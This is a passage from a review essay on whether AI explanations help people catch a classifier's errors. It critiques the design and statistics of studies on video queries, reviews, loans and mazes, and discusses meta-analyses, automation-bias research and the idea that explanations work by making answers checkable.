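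Guo and colleagues recommend running a pilot without explanations before building any of these groups, because explanations can help only where people would otherwise make mistakes. If people who see only the answer already get 97 of 100 questions right, explanations can add at most three. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, which a pilot could have predicted.

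### Which wrong answers people see

If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of people who see 20 random answers will see no errors. Researchers therefore raise the share of wrong answers, as Nourani and colleagues did. But participants then use a less reliable system than real users would, which may make them more suspicious. One solution is to test the same interface at two error rates, such as 20 and 5 per cent, and see whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

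The result also depends on which errors people see, and everyone in the query experiment saw the same four. Suppose explanations made no difference to how easily people caught three of them, while the fourth involved a few seconds of carrot-cutting in a long video, and explanations reduced the share of people who missed it from 80 to 40 per cent. The average benefit would be 10 percentage points, all from one question. Repeating the study with the same errors and 10,000 people would give the same 10 points and a tiny p-value, but explanations might not help people catch four different errors.

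Nourani and colleagues averaged each person's results and compared the averages. This shows whether the result would probably hold for new people who answered the same questions, but not whether it would hold for new questions, which a designer needs to know.

To learn whether explanations help people catch errors beyond the ones tested, researchers should treat the questions as a random sample from a larger population, just as they treat the participants. Suppose the benefit of explanations varies from error to error with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over four errors has a standard error of 20 / √4, or 10 points, however many people take part. With 40 errors, it would be about 3 points.

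A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of sampling into account. For a person who sees a wrong answer, it might take this form:

log-odds of accepting = *b* + *ex* + *u* + *v* + *wx*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the person accepts the answer to the chance that they reject it. Here *x* is 1 if the person sees explanations and 0 if not, *b* is a baseline, and *e* is the average effect of explanations. The term *u* is the person's general tendency to accept wrong answers, *v* reflects how convincing this wrong answer is, and *w* is the difference between the effect of explanations on this answer and *e*. If *w* varies a lot, the estimate of *e* becomes less certain.

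Four errors are too few to estimate that variation. Researchers can include more without lengthening the session if they build a large pool and give each participant a different random selection. The pool should be a random sample of the system's real mistakes. The hand-picked kitchen policies suited a study of first impressions, but the results don't describe a typical policy.

### How many people and how many errors

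A study's power is its chance of finding a significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

Each group in the query experiment had 38 to 40 people who saw four wrong answers each, which gives 152 to 160 chances to miss an error. If people miss about 45 per cent of errors, the smallest difference between two groups that a study of this size has 80 per cent power to detect is about

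2.8 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 156) = 0.16

or 16 percentage points. (The 2.8 combines the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 80 per cent power.) Explanations would have to reduce missed errors from 45 per cent to about 29.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats one person's four answers as independent, when a careless person may miss all four. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 156 trials are equivalent to about 98 independent ones, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 20 points. Tripling the number of wrong answers each person sees would lower it to about 16 points, while tripling the number of people instead would lower it to about 11.

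So even if Nourani and colleagues had reported missed errors separately, they could have expected to find only a large effect.

The kitchen-policy experiment had 54 students with explanations and 56 without, which gave it 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 2.8 × √(1/54 + 1/56), or about 0.53 standard deviations. Suppose students typically judged 30 per cent of the eight main policies wrongly. Chance alone would then give their scores a standard deviation of about 16 points, so explanations would have had to prevent nearly a third of the errors for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

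If scores follow a bell curve, the accuracy benefit in the query experiment was about 0.55 standard deviations. The kitchen-policy experiment had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit that large, but only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting one half the size. Its null result is therefore some evidence against a large benefit but very little against a modest one. Nourani and colleagues report only that explanations had no significant effect on task error, and give neither the size of the difference nor a confidence interval. To argue that explanations are useless, researchers would have to name the smallest benefit worth having and show that the confidence interval excludes a benefit that large.

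### What people know and what they stand to lose

Many studies conclude that people rely on AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that a study can support such a claim only if it gives participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know which choices they have, what might be true, how likely each possibility is given what they see, and how the researchers will score their choices. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 met this standard in at least one group.

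The researchers illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time predicts delays, and participants lose 50 cents for each bad decision. Those who see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong advice, and the study's conclusion is that explanations cause overreliance. But nobody told participants how often flights are late, and the AI's "confidence" could mean several things, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't have worked out when to follow the advice. The study can therefore show that one group followed more wrong advice than the other, but not that people followed the advice too often.

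The query experiment has a similar gap. Participants could settle almost any question by watching the whole video, so they mainly had to decide how long to keep checking. The researchers set no time limit and paid a fixed hourly rate, so participants faced no clear penalty for taking longer or answering wrongly. People who saw false explanations were faster but less accurate than people who saw only the answer. Judging whether that result was worse overall requires some idea of how much accuracy people should give up to save a minute.

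A better design would give people a fixed session and a queue of cases, with points for right answers and a larger penalty for missed errors. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse the results. With a time limit, any benefit from explanations should show up more as fewer mistakes and less as saved time. A pilot can help set the limit, which is too long if nearly everyone gets nearly everything right and too short if most people are close to guessing.

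The participants should also resemble the people who will do the real job. Crowd workers and students are reasonable stand-ins for someone checking cooking videos, but not for a radiologist. Both groups had little to lose from a wrong answer. In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, instead of people to make the decisions. This is a cheap way to test a design, but it can't show whether people will catch errors.

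### Telling people the right answer

Participants in the query experiment saw the correct answer after every question, but real overseers rarely get such feedback. For example, a clerk who rejects a good loan applicant on bad advice will probably never learn that the decision was wrong.

Feedback could make explanations look less useful than they are if people who see only answers learn from it where the system tends to fail. It could also make explanations look too useful if the people who see them learn which kinds accompany wrong answers. Hullman and colleagues point out that a single trial teaches people little, so studies that rely on feedback usually need many trials. The query experiment had only 20 trials.

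False explanations led people to reject right answers even though the feedback kept showing them that the system was usually right. Without feedback, the harm might have been greater.

Researchers can look for such learning by comparing early questions with late ones. They can also avoid most of it by giving feedback only during practice and telling everyone the system's accuracy before the main task. The kitchen-policy experiment didn't tell students whether their answers were correct, which is closer to real oversight.

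### Whom to exclude

Some people in online studies click without reading, and removing them is reasonable. The rule for removing them should not depend on the outcome the study measures.

In the query experiment, Nourani and colleagues removed people whose share of wrong answers was unusually high or low. They took the range covering the middle half of the scores and dropped any score that fell outside it by more than one and a half times its width. If the middle half of people got between 10 and 20 per cent of questions wrong, the rule would drop anyone above 35 per cent. But if explanations badly mislead a few people, dropping those people makes the explanations look safer than they are.

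The exclusions removed two of the 40 people in the true-explanation group, two in the no-AI group and none in the other groups. The paper doesn't report which rule excluded each person. In the worst case, the two people removed from the true-explanation group made more errors than anyone else in that group or the answer-only group. Including them would then raise the p-value for the comparison between those two groups from about 0.02 to about 0.06, and the main finding on accuracy would no longer be significant.

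The worst case may well be false, and some of the exclusions seem justified. One participant got all 20 yes/no questions wrong. Guessing would produce that result about once in a million attempts, so this person had probably misunderstood the buttons.

The study also had a better safeguard. It asked two extra questions, such as "Is the sky dark during the night?", which people could answer without the video or the system. The kitchen-policy experiment excluded people only for failing an attention check, but that check was the hand-washing policy. A student who trusted the system too much might fail it by not watching the videos, so the check may have excluded some of the people whose behaviour the researchers wanted to study.

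The safest approach is to test attention during practice, before assigning anyone to a group, so that explanations can't affect who stays in the study. Researchers who must exclude people later should report how many they excluded from each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

### Planning the analysis

Researchers should name their main measure before they see any results. For this question it should be the missed-error rate, reported with wrongful rejections and time. The kitchen-policy paper states its hypotheses clearly, but those hypotheses refer to broad ideas such as "usage and reliance". The researchers tested 11 measures for up to three effects each, or about 30 tests in all. If neither explanations nor order had made any difference, one or two of those tests would still probably have come out significant.

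The effect of order on task error had a p-value of about 0.012. A strict correction for 11 measures would require a value below about 0.005. This is arguably too harsh, since some of the measures overlap, but the finding still needs a repeat experiment that declares task error as its main measure.

Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating the experiment in advance. Researchers generate plausible answers from imaginary participants with a known effect built in, run the planned analysis on such data many times, and count how often it detects the effect. A simulation would have revealed the problem with four wrong answers before anyone was recruited.

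### Why the two video studies don't settle when explanations help

Explanations reduced errors in the query experiment but did not significantly reduce them in the kitchen-policy experiment. Roy and colleagues draw separate lessons from this for "relatively easy" and "relatively harder" tasks, and recommend detailed explanations for easy tasks if the system is accurate. But the two experiments differed in much more than difficulty.

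| | Query experiment | Kitchen-policy experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 questions, each about one video | Nine policies across 30 videos |
| Who chose the queries | Researchers | Participants |
| System's output | "Yes" or "no" | Lists of matching and non-matching videos |
| Participants | Paid crowd workers | Students earning class credit |
| Correct answer shown | After every question | No |
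| System's vocabulary | 28 labels | 35 labels |
| Errors people met | The same four | Depended on their searches |

Any of these differences could explain why the results diverged. Students may have been less motivated than paid workers, or the workers may have learned from feedback how to use the explanations.

It isn't clear that the two results differ. One was significant and the other wasn't, but with groups of these sizes, the benefits would have to differ by about 0.58 standard deviations for the difference itself to be significant. The benefit in the query experiment was about 0.55, so the difference would not quite have been significant even if explanations had had no effect on the students' scores.

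A single experiment could test the idea properly. It would use one collection of videos, one version of the system and a pool of claims such as "On Wednesday, somebody cut a carrot on a round board". Half the participants would see the relevant video with the system's answer, and the other half would have to use the search tool to find the video. Half of each group, chosen at random, would get explanations. Pay, instructions and feedback would be the same for everyone.

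The claims would also vary in difficulty, which is separate from freedom to search. Finding a video of someone peeling an onion may be easy, while telling a carrot from a parsnip in a single dark clip may be hard. A pilot group with no AI could show which claims people find hard, and every participant would then get both easy and hard claims. If difficulty determines how much explanations help, they should help more with easy claims whether or not people have to search. If searching determines it, explanations should help less in the search groups, even with easy claims.

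Such a study would have to be large. If each of the four groups had 250 people, and each person judged 24 claims, six of which the system got wrong, the study could detect a difference of about 10 points in the reduction in missed errors between people who search and people who don't. This assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers. Allowing for variation between claims would raise the minimum detectable difference somewhat, but a pool of 60 or more wrong answers would keep the increase small. Recording which videos people opened would show which errors searchers never came across and which they saw and accepted.

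## Results from other classifiers and from pooled studies

Other researchers have tested explanations on book reviews, law-school questions, apartment prices and loan applications instead of short video clips. Some also report how people did on the questions the system got wrong, which the two video experiments did not.

### Beating both the person and the system

A person and a system achieve complementary performance if together they do better than either would alone. If they don't, then on accuracy alone it would be better to leave the decision to whichever of the two is more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked back at studies that had credited explanations with improving people's decisions. In each study they tabulated, the system would have done better without the person. Some of their examples:

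| Task | Person alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| Predicting income category | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% correct | 75% correct | 74% correct |
| Predicting house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

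People improved a great deal in these studies, but they did so by moving towards a system that was much better than they were.

The house prices come from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which used regression models. These predict a number instead of a label, so they are nearly always wrong by some amount. A model that used only two features priced one apartment at $1,680,000, which was $20,000 too low, and another at $1,190,000, which was $541,000 too high. A version with eight features still priced the second apartment about $450,000 too high.

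Someone who sees the second price can accept it, ignore it or choose a price in between. To count missed errors here, a researcher would have to decide how far off a price must be to count as an error, and how far a person must move away from it to count as having caught the error. Using the average error avoids both decisions, but the average can be the same whether people corrected a few huge mistakes or made small improvements everywhere.

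### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues suspected that complementary performance was rare partly because the systems in earlier studies were so much more accurate than the participants. If a system is right on almost everything a person gets right, the person has little to contribute. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI would be about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks:

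- **Beer reviews.** People judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. The AI was right on 84 per cent.
- **Book reviews.** The task was the same, with 50 reviews from Amazon, and the AI was again right on 84 per cent.
- **Law-school admission questions.** People answered 20 multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning, each with four options. The AI was right on 65 per cent.

The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained further for each task. One group in each task worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest saw the answer, the score and an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. In the review tasks, the largest bonuses required more than 90 per cent correct, so nobody could earn them by copying the AI.

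For the reviews, most explanations were coloured highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Some groups saw highlights only for the AI's answer, while others also saw them for the opposite answer. In an adaptive version, the second set of highlights appeared only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers also tried phrases chosen by a person, in case the automatic highlights were poor.

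Every group that had the AI's help showed complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score got 89 per cent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on beer reviews, book reviews or law-school questions. On beer reviews, people who also saw highlighted phrases for the AI's answer got 88 per cent (p = 0.24 for the difference). Highlighted phrases chosen by a person did no better than those chosen automatically.

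On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent on the questions the AI got wrong. According to the paper's abstract, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This fits the results for beer reviews and law-school questions, but not for book reviews.

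Bansal and colleagues suggest that the book reviews differed because most people could, without help, correctly judge the ones the AI got wrong. Participants may have learned to discount the AI after seeing several obvious mistakes, and they reported ignoring it more often than people in the other tasks did. This is a plausible guess, but it rests on one task in which everyone saw the same eight wrong answers.

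The way one of the researchers wrote the law-school explanations probably made wrong answers more persuasive. The researcher wrote them by hand because no automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for these questions. For the correct option, the researcher condensed the explanation in a preparation book. The book didn't defend the wrong options, so the researcher wrote an argument for each, in the same tone and at a similar length. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants therefore read a competent argument for it, with nothing in its style to suggest that the answer was wrong.

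### When a confidence score already does the work

In the review tasks, the AI's confidence was also a strong guide to its errors, even without explanations. To design the adaptive version, the researchers divided each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence. In both tasks, the 25 low-confidence answers included seven of the AI's eight errors. Answers in that half were therefore wrong 28 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in the other half.

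People who saw only the score therefore already knew which reviews to read carefully. Highlights could still help them judge those reviews or catch the one confident mistake, but they didn't need highlights as a general warning. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found, when they reanalysed the experiment, that most of these explanations contained little that people could use.

The adaptive version was meant to make people trust the AI when it was confident and think for themselves when it wasn't. It lowered agreement with low-confidence answers but did not significantly improve final accuracy. Bansal and colleagues point out that a person who doubts an answer must still find the right one. That is harder with four options than with two.

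A confidence score can also mislead, as it did in a more recent experiment on loans. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people recruited online to accept or reject loan applications with 11 attributes, such as income and credit history. Each person decided eight practice cases with feedback, then eight more without feedback. The AI was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right on five of the last eight cases.

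One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answer, its confidence and its accuracy of 83 per cent on test data. The other four groups also saw one of these explanations:

- **Examples:** three similar past applications, with the AI's answer for each.
- **Features:** a bar chart of how much each attribute counted for or against the answer.
- **Rules:** a set of conditions under which the AI nearly always gives that answer.
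- **Counterfactuals:** three altered versions of the application that would have led the AI to the opposite answer.

None of the explanations raised accuracy significantly under the study's strict threshold. High confidence had a much clearer effect, more than tripling the odds that people would follow the AI. But only two of the four high-confidence answers were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence answers. This was a side effect of choosing the cases to balance several properties, and it misled people who sensibly trusted the more confident answers.

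The results for each application correspond to the 240 people who saw AI advice. On average, they accepted 77 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 69 per cent of its right ones. They judged about 52 per cent of applications correctly, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 62.5 per cent. These participants had no reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but eight applications are too few to conclude that people judge loans badly in general.

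Counterfactuals may have been an exception. In a follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano found that counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, but that this effect was 0.84 smaller when the AI was right. They take this to mean that counterfactuals help overall but sometimes confuse people when the AI is correct. Under the usual coding for such a model, though, the 0.87 applies only to cases where the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals would then have multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right.

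If that reading is right, counterfactuals helped people with the system's errors. The evidence is fragile, however, because the researchers had not planned the test and each person saw only three wrong answers. The test also compared people who saw counterfactuals with people who had no AI, so it doesn't show that they caught more errors than people who saw the AI's answer alone. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar charts, which is one more reason not to choose explanations by how clear people say they are.

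### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Meta-analyses of explanations have pooled two different comparisons. The first compares people who have an AI with explanations to people who have no AI, which measures the benefit of the AI and its explanations together. The second compares people who have an AI with explanations to people who have the same AI without them, which measures what the explanations themselves add.

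To combine studies with different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives a standardised mean difference. A value of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Both covered only classification tasks scored by accuracy, so predicting apartment prices would not have qualified. Many studies tested several explanations, and each explanation contributed its own estimate to the pool.

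| Comparison and analysis | Estimates pooled | Average effect (95% interval) | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explained AI against no AI** | | | |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| Haag, 2026 | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| **Explained AI against AI alone** | | | |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Haag, 2026 | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

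The last column gives I², the share of the variation between estimates that chance doesn't explain. If every study had the same true effect, I² would be close to zero.

People given an AI's answers with explanations clearly do better than people with no AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect of 0.52 means that a random person from the first group would outscore a random person from the second about 64 per cent of the time. Adding explanations to an AI's answers has an effect of 0.09, which means that a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with the answers alone about 52.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. On the beer reviews, where scores had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point, or a quarter of one review out of 50.

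The abstract of Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 analysis reports a positive effect of explainable AI and no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. Both statements are correct, but an article that quotes only the first can make explanations look several times more useful than they are.

The two analyses also classify bare confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, while Haag grouped them with AI alone. As a result, the second comparison in the 2022 analysis includes no estimates from the large experiment on reviews and law-school questions, because every group with AI help in that experiment counted as having explanations.

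### How firm is the small gain?

The result of the second comparison has changed little as studies have accumulated. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version with 16 studies, also found an average of 0.09, but with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The larger sample narrowed the interval just enough to exclude zero. These analyses share many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

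Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, using a standard tool from medical research. Common problems were unclear methods for assigning people to groups, removal of participants after assignment, and no plan published in advance. A study could still be rated low-risk if its only problem was the missing plan. The estimated benefit of explanations over AI alone rose with the risk of bias, from 0.05 in low-risk studies to 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The differences between the three were statistically significant.

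Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. For the low-risk studies alone, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. The best evidence is therefore compatible with no benefit, and it makes a large average benefit unlikely. Only four studies were rated high-risk, so how much they overstate the benefit is uncertain. Haag found no such pattern when comparing explained AI with no AI.

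The interval around 0.09 may also be too narrow, because the 68 estimates come from at most 33 studies, and estimates from the same study share a task, a system and often the same wrong answers. Haag reduced the size of each shared control group to avoid counting it repeatedly, but the other overlap remains. The lower end of the interval is only 0.01, so a slightly wider one would include zero.

Some explanations may be useful even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects in other studies, not just the uncertainty in the average. For explanations compared with AI alone, it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. This range includes the accuracy benefit in the query experiment, about 0.55, and harm of the same size.

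It is less clear why explanations work better in some cases than in others. Haag compared explanations based on features, examples and counterfactuals, and found no significant difference between them. Removing five unusual estimates cut I² from 50 to 15 per cent and left the average almost unchanged, so a few conditions accounted for most of the variation. Too few studies reported factors such as users' knowledge of AI for Haag to test whether they mattered, and Haag could not test the effect of the systems' accuracy either.

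### Why pooled accuracy can't settle the matter

None of these averages shows whether people missed fewer errors, because accuracy, like error per trial, counts both kinds of mistake in the same way. In this invented example, a system gets 84 of 100 yes/no questions right:

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8 | 6 | 86% |
| Explanation A | 8 | 5 | 87% |
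| Explanation B | 4 | 9 | 87% |

Suppose explanation A helps people catch one more error, while explanation B makes them miss three more errors but accept four right answers they would otherwise have rejected. A meta-analysis of accuracy would show the same gain for both.

The second pattern is a real possibility because many of the systems in this literature were more accurate than their users. With the fake hotel reviews, people alone were barely better than chance, while the system was right 87 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the system would be right in about 87 per cent of disagreements. Anything that made people defer to the system more often, even a message telling them to trust it, would then correct far more decisions than it made wrong. Accuracy would rise, but people would also miss more of the system's errors.

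Researchers could pool missed errors directly only if each study reported how often people in each group accepted right and wrong answers. They would also have to account for differences in the share of wrong answers, which ranged from about one in six in the review tasks to three in eight in the loan experiment.

### What people do with wrong advice

Research on automation bias comes closer to measuring missed errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. These studies most often measured automation bias as agreement with wrong recommendations.

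Wrong advice can sharply reduce even experts' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to risk categories after showing them an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Bond and colleagues had 30 physicians read electrocardiograms. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other physicians.

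These figures show how much is at stake, but not whether explanations help. For that, a study has to compare how people respond to wrong advice with and without an explanation, or with different ones. The review describes several that bear on this:

- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps that marked the parts of a mammogram behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.
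- Naiseh and colleagues found that varying the format of explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to detect wrong recommendations.
- Jacobs and colleagues found that simple explanations with little information made people most vulnerable to wrong advice.
- Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations increased mental load and made the information harder to process.

The cooking system's coloured bars also direct attention, so they could have the same drawback when the evidence of a mistake is elsewhere in the video. Matzen and colleagues found that people have more trouble noticing a target the AI missed than a false alarm. Nourani and colleagues expected much the same of the students who searched the kitchen videos.

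One approach in the review, "cognitive forcing", did reduce missed errors. It requires people to do some thinking before they can use the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in a study after their work on plates of food. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. They accepted the AI's wrong answers significantly less often than people who simply received explanations, and did about equally well when the AI was right. But participants liked and trusted these designs less because they took more effort.

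Other studies also found that it matters when people see the AI's suggestion. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw it before forming their own judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI first improved diagnostic accuracy overall but made wrong advice more influential, so accuracy and missed errors again rose together.

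Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often insufficient to reduce automation bias and that getting people to check for themselves is more promising. Their review is limited support for this because it describes individual results without estimating an average effect, and it excludes conference papers, where much of the research on explanations appears. It also counts Nourani and colleagues' work on first impressions as evidence of automation bias, although the kitchen-policy experiment never measured whether students accepted wrong answers without checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc didn't find automation bias in their study of employment decisions, where people followed advice mainly when it matched their stereotypes.

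### Better judgement or more acceptance

One can still be optimistic about explanations, because their average effect on accuracy is slightly positive and that average combines good explanations with bad ones. Many of the systems were also poor tests, since an explanation has little chance to help if a confidence score already identifies most of the errors or if participants know nothing about the subject. The book-review results suggest that explanations can improve accuracy on the questions a system gets wrong, and the loan experiment weakly suggests the same.

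The opposing argument is that explanations give people a reason to agree with the system. Most explanation methods pick out whatever supports the system's answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a cheerful opening sentence is highlighted to support the verdict "positive", a reader who stops there will miss the damning last line. Bansal and colleagues noticed this in their pilot study, where highlights for both verdicts did less harm on wrong answers than highlights for the AI's verdict alone, but also helped less on right answers.

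The second argument fits more of the studies that report wrong answers separately. People seem to have accepted wrong answers more often on the beer reviews and law-school questions, and the heatmaps had a similar effect on radiologists. Several other studies found no improvement in how people handled wrong advice. But few of these studies tested whether acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, which would indicate better judgement.

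Whether greater acceptance is bad depends on what the person is meant to do. A hospital that asks radiologists to review an AI's findings gains little from a display that makes them agree with the AI more often, even if their average accuracy goes up.

The book reviews are the most useful exception because they suggest when an explanation might do more than persuade. Most participants could recognise the AI's mistakes by reading the review, so they could test a highlighted phrase against the text. They could not test the loan explanations this way, because a bar chart of an applicant's income and credit history doesn't show whether that person will repay.

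## Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, builds a general theory on the difference between explanations people can test, like the highlights in the book reviews, and those they can't, like the bar charts for the loans. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves someone's decision about a single case only to the extent that it helps them verify whether the answer is right.

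The cooking system's display includes both kinds of explanation. A clip of somebody cutting a carrot is enough to confirm a "yes" answer, however the network reached it, but a component score of 60 per cent for "carrot" gives the viewer nothing to check.

Fok and Weld point out that an explanation can help a person check an answer even if it misdescribes how the system reached that answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model would be truthful but wouldn't help someone check one answer. Fok and Weld apply this argument only to isolated decisions, not to repairing a system.

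### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to the solutions of mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One example is colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. Similarly, following a line drawn through a maze is much quicker than finding the way out.

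Easy checking can make even a poor system useful. Suppose a system is right on a share *a* of cases and a person working alone is right on a share *h*. If explanations let the person recognise every right answer, they can accept those and solve the other cases themselves. Their accuracy is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

as long as the cases the system gets wrong are no harder for the person than the rest. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 per cent of the time. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone would reach 82 per cent with its help, and someone who is 50 per cent accurate would reach 55. Without a way to check, both would do best to ignore it.

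The idea has a precedent in research on group problem solving. Psychologists found that when a puzzle's answer can be shown to be correct, a group needed only one member who had the solution, as long as the others could see that it was right. Seeing this takes some knowledge, which the non-experts in the bird study lacked.

An explanation can make an answer easier to check without fully verifying it. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90 per cent of the way through a maze would still help, because the viewer has little left to do. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, they expect a line to the recommended exit to help very little, because the viewer would still have to solve the maze for the other two. Lines to all three exits would let the viewer compare the routes.

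To support the theory, they list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments and judge whether the explanations in each allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In 21 tasks, the explanations did not allow verification, and people using the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and people using the AI outperformed both. These five were trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people answered with an interactive language model. In the other three, people using the AI outperformed both even though the explanations did not allow verification, but so did people who saw only answers and confidence scores.

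This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. They count the kitchen-policy experiment as one where the explanations didn't allow verification and people using the AI didn't outperform both the AI alone and people alone. But the experiment had no group working without AI, so it couldn't compare the two groups of people. Whether its explanations allowed verification also depends on the answer being checked. The bars let a student verify that an open video showed a carrot, but not that the staff had followed the policy all week.

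Confidence scores are also more useful than the theory implies. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, a low score was a good guide to which answers to check first, although it doesn't show that an answer is wrong.

### Whether people bother to check

People may accept an answer without checking it even when they could. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce missed errors if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided, but do little if reading it takes as long as the task itself, which the researchers think was roughly the case in many earlier studies.

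In five experiments, 731 people recruited online were shown mazes and had to say which of four exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the mistake. The mazes were small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50).

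The paper gives percentages only in charts, but it reports estimates from statistical models. These appear to be differences in log-odds, which the table converts into odds ratios. A ratio of 5, for example, means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were five times as high in the first condition as in the second.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only against drawn route | Small | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
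| Answer only against drawn route | Medium | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Answer only against drawn route | Large | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Written directions against drawn route | Medium | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
| Written directions against drawn route | Large | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents | Large | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |
| Answer only against drawn route, with bonuses | Large | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |

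If people accepted 60 per cent of wrong answers in large mazes without the route (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean that they accepted only about 21 per cent with it. The benefit appeared again in the experiment with bonuses, so it is reasonably secure.

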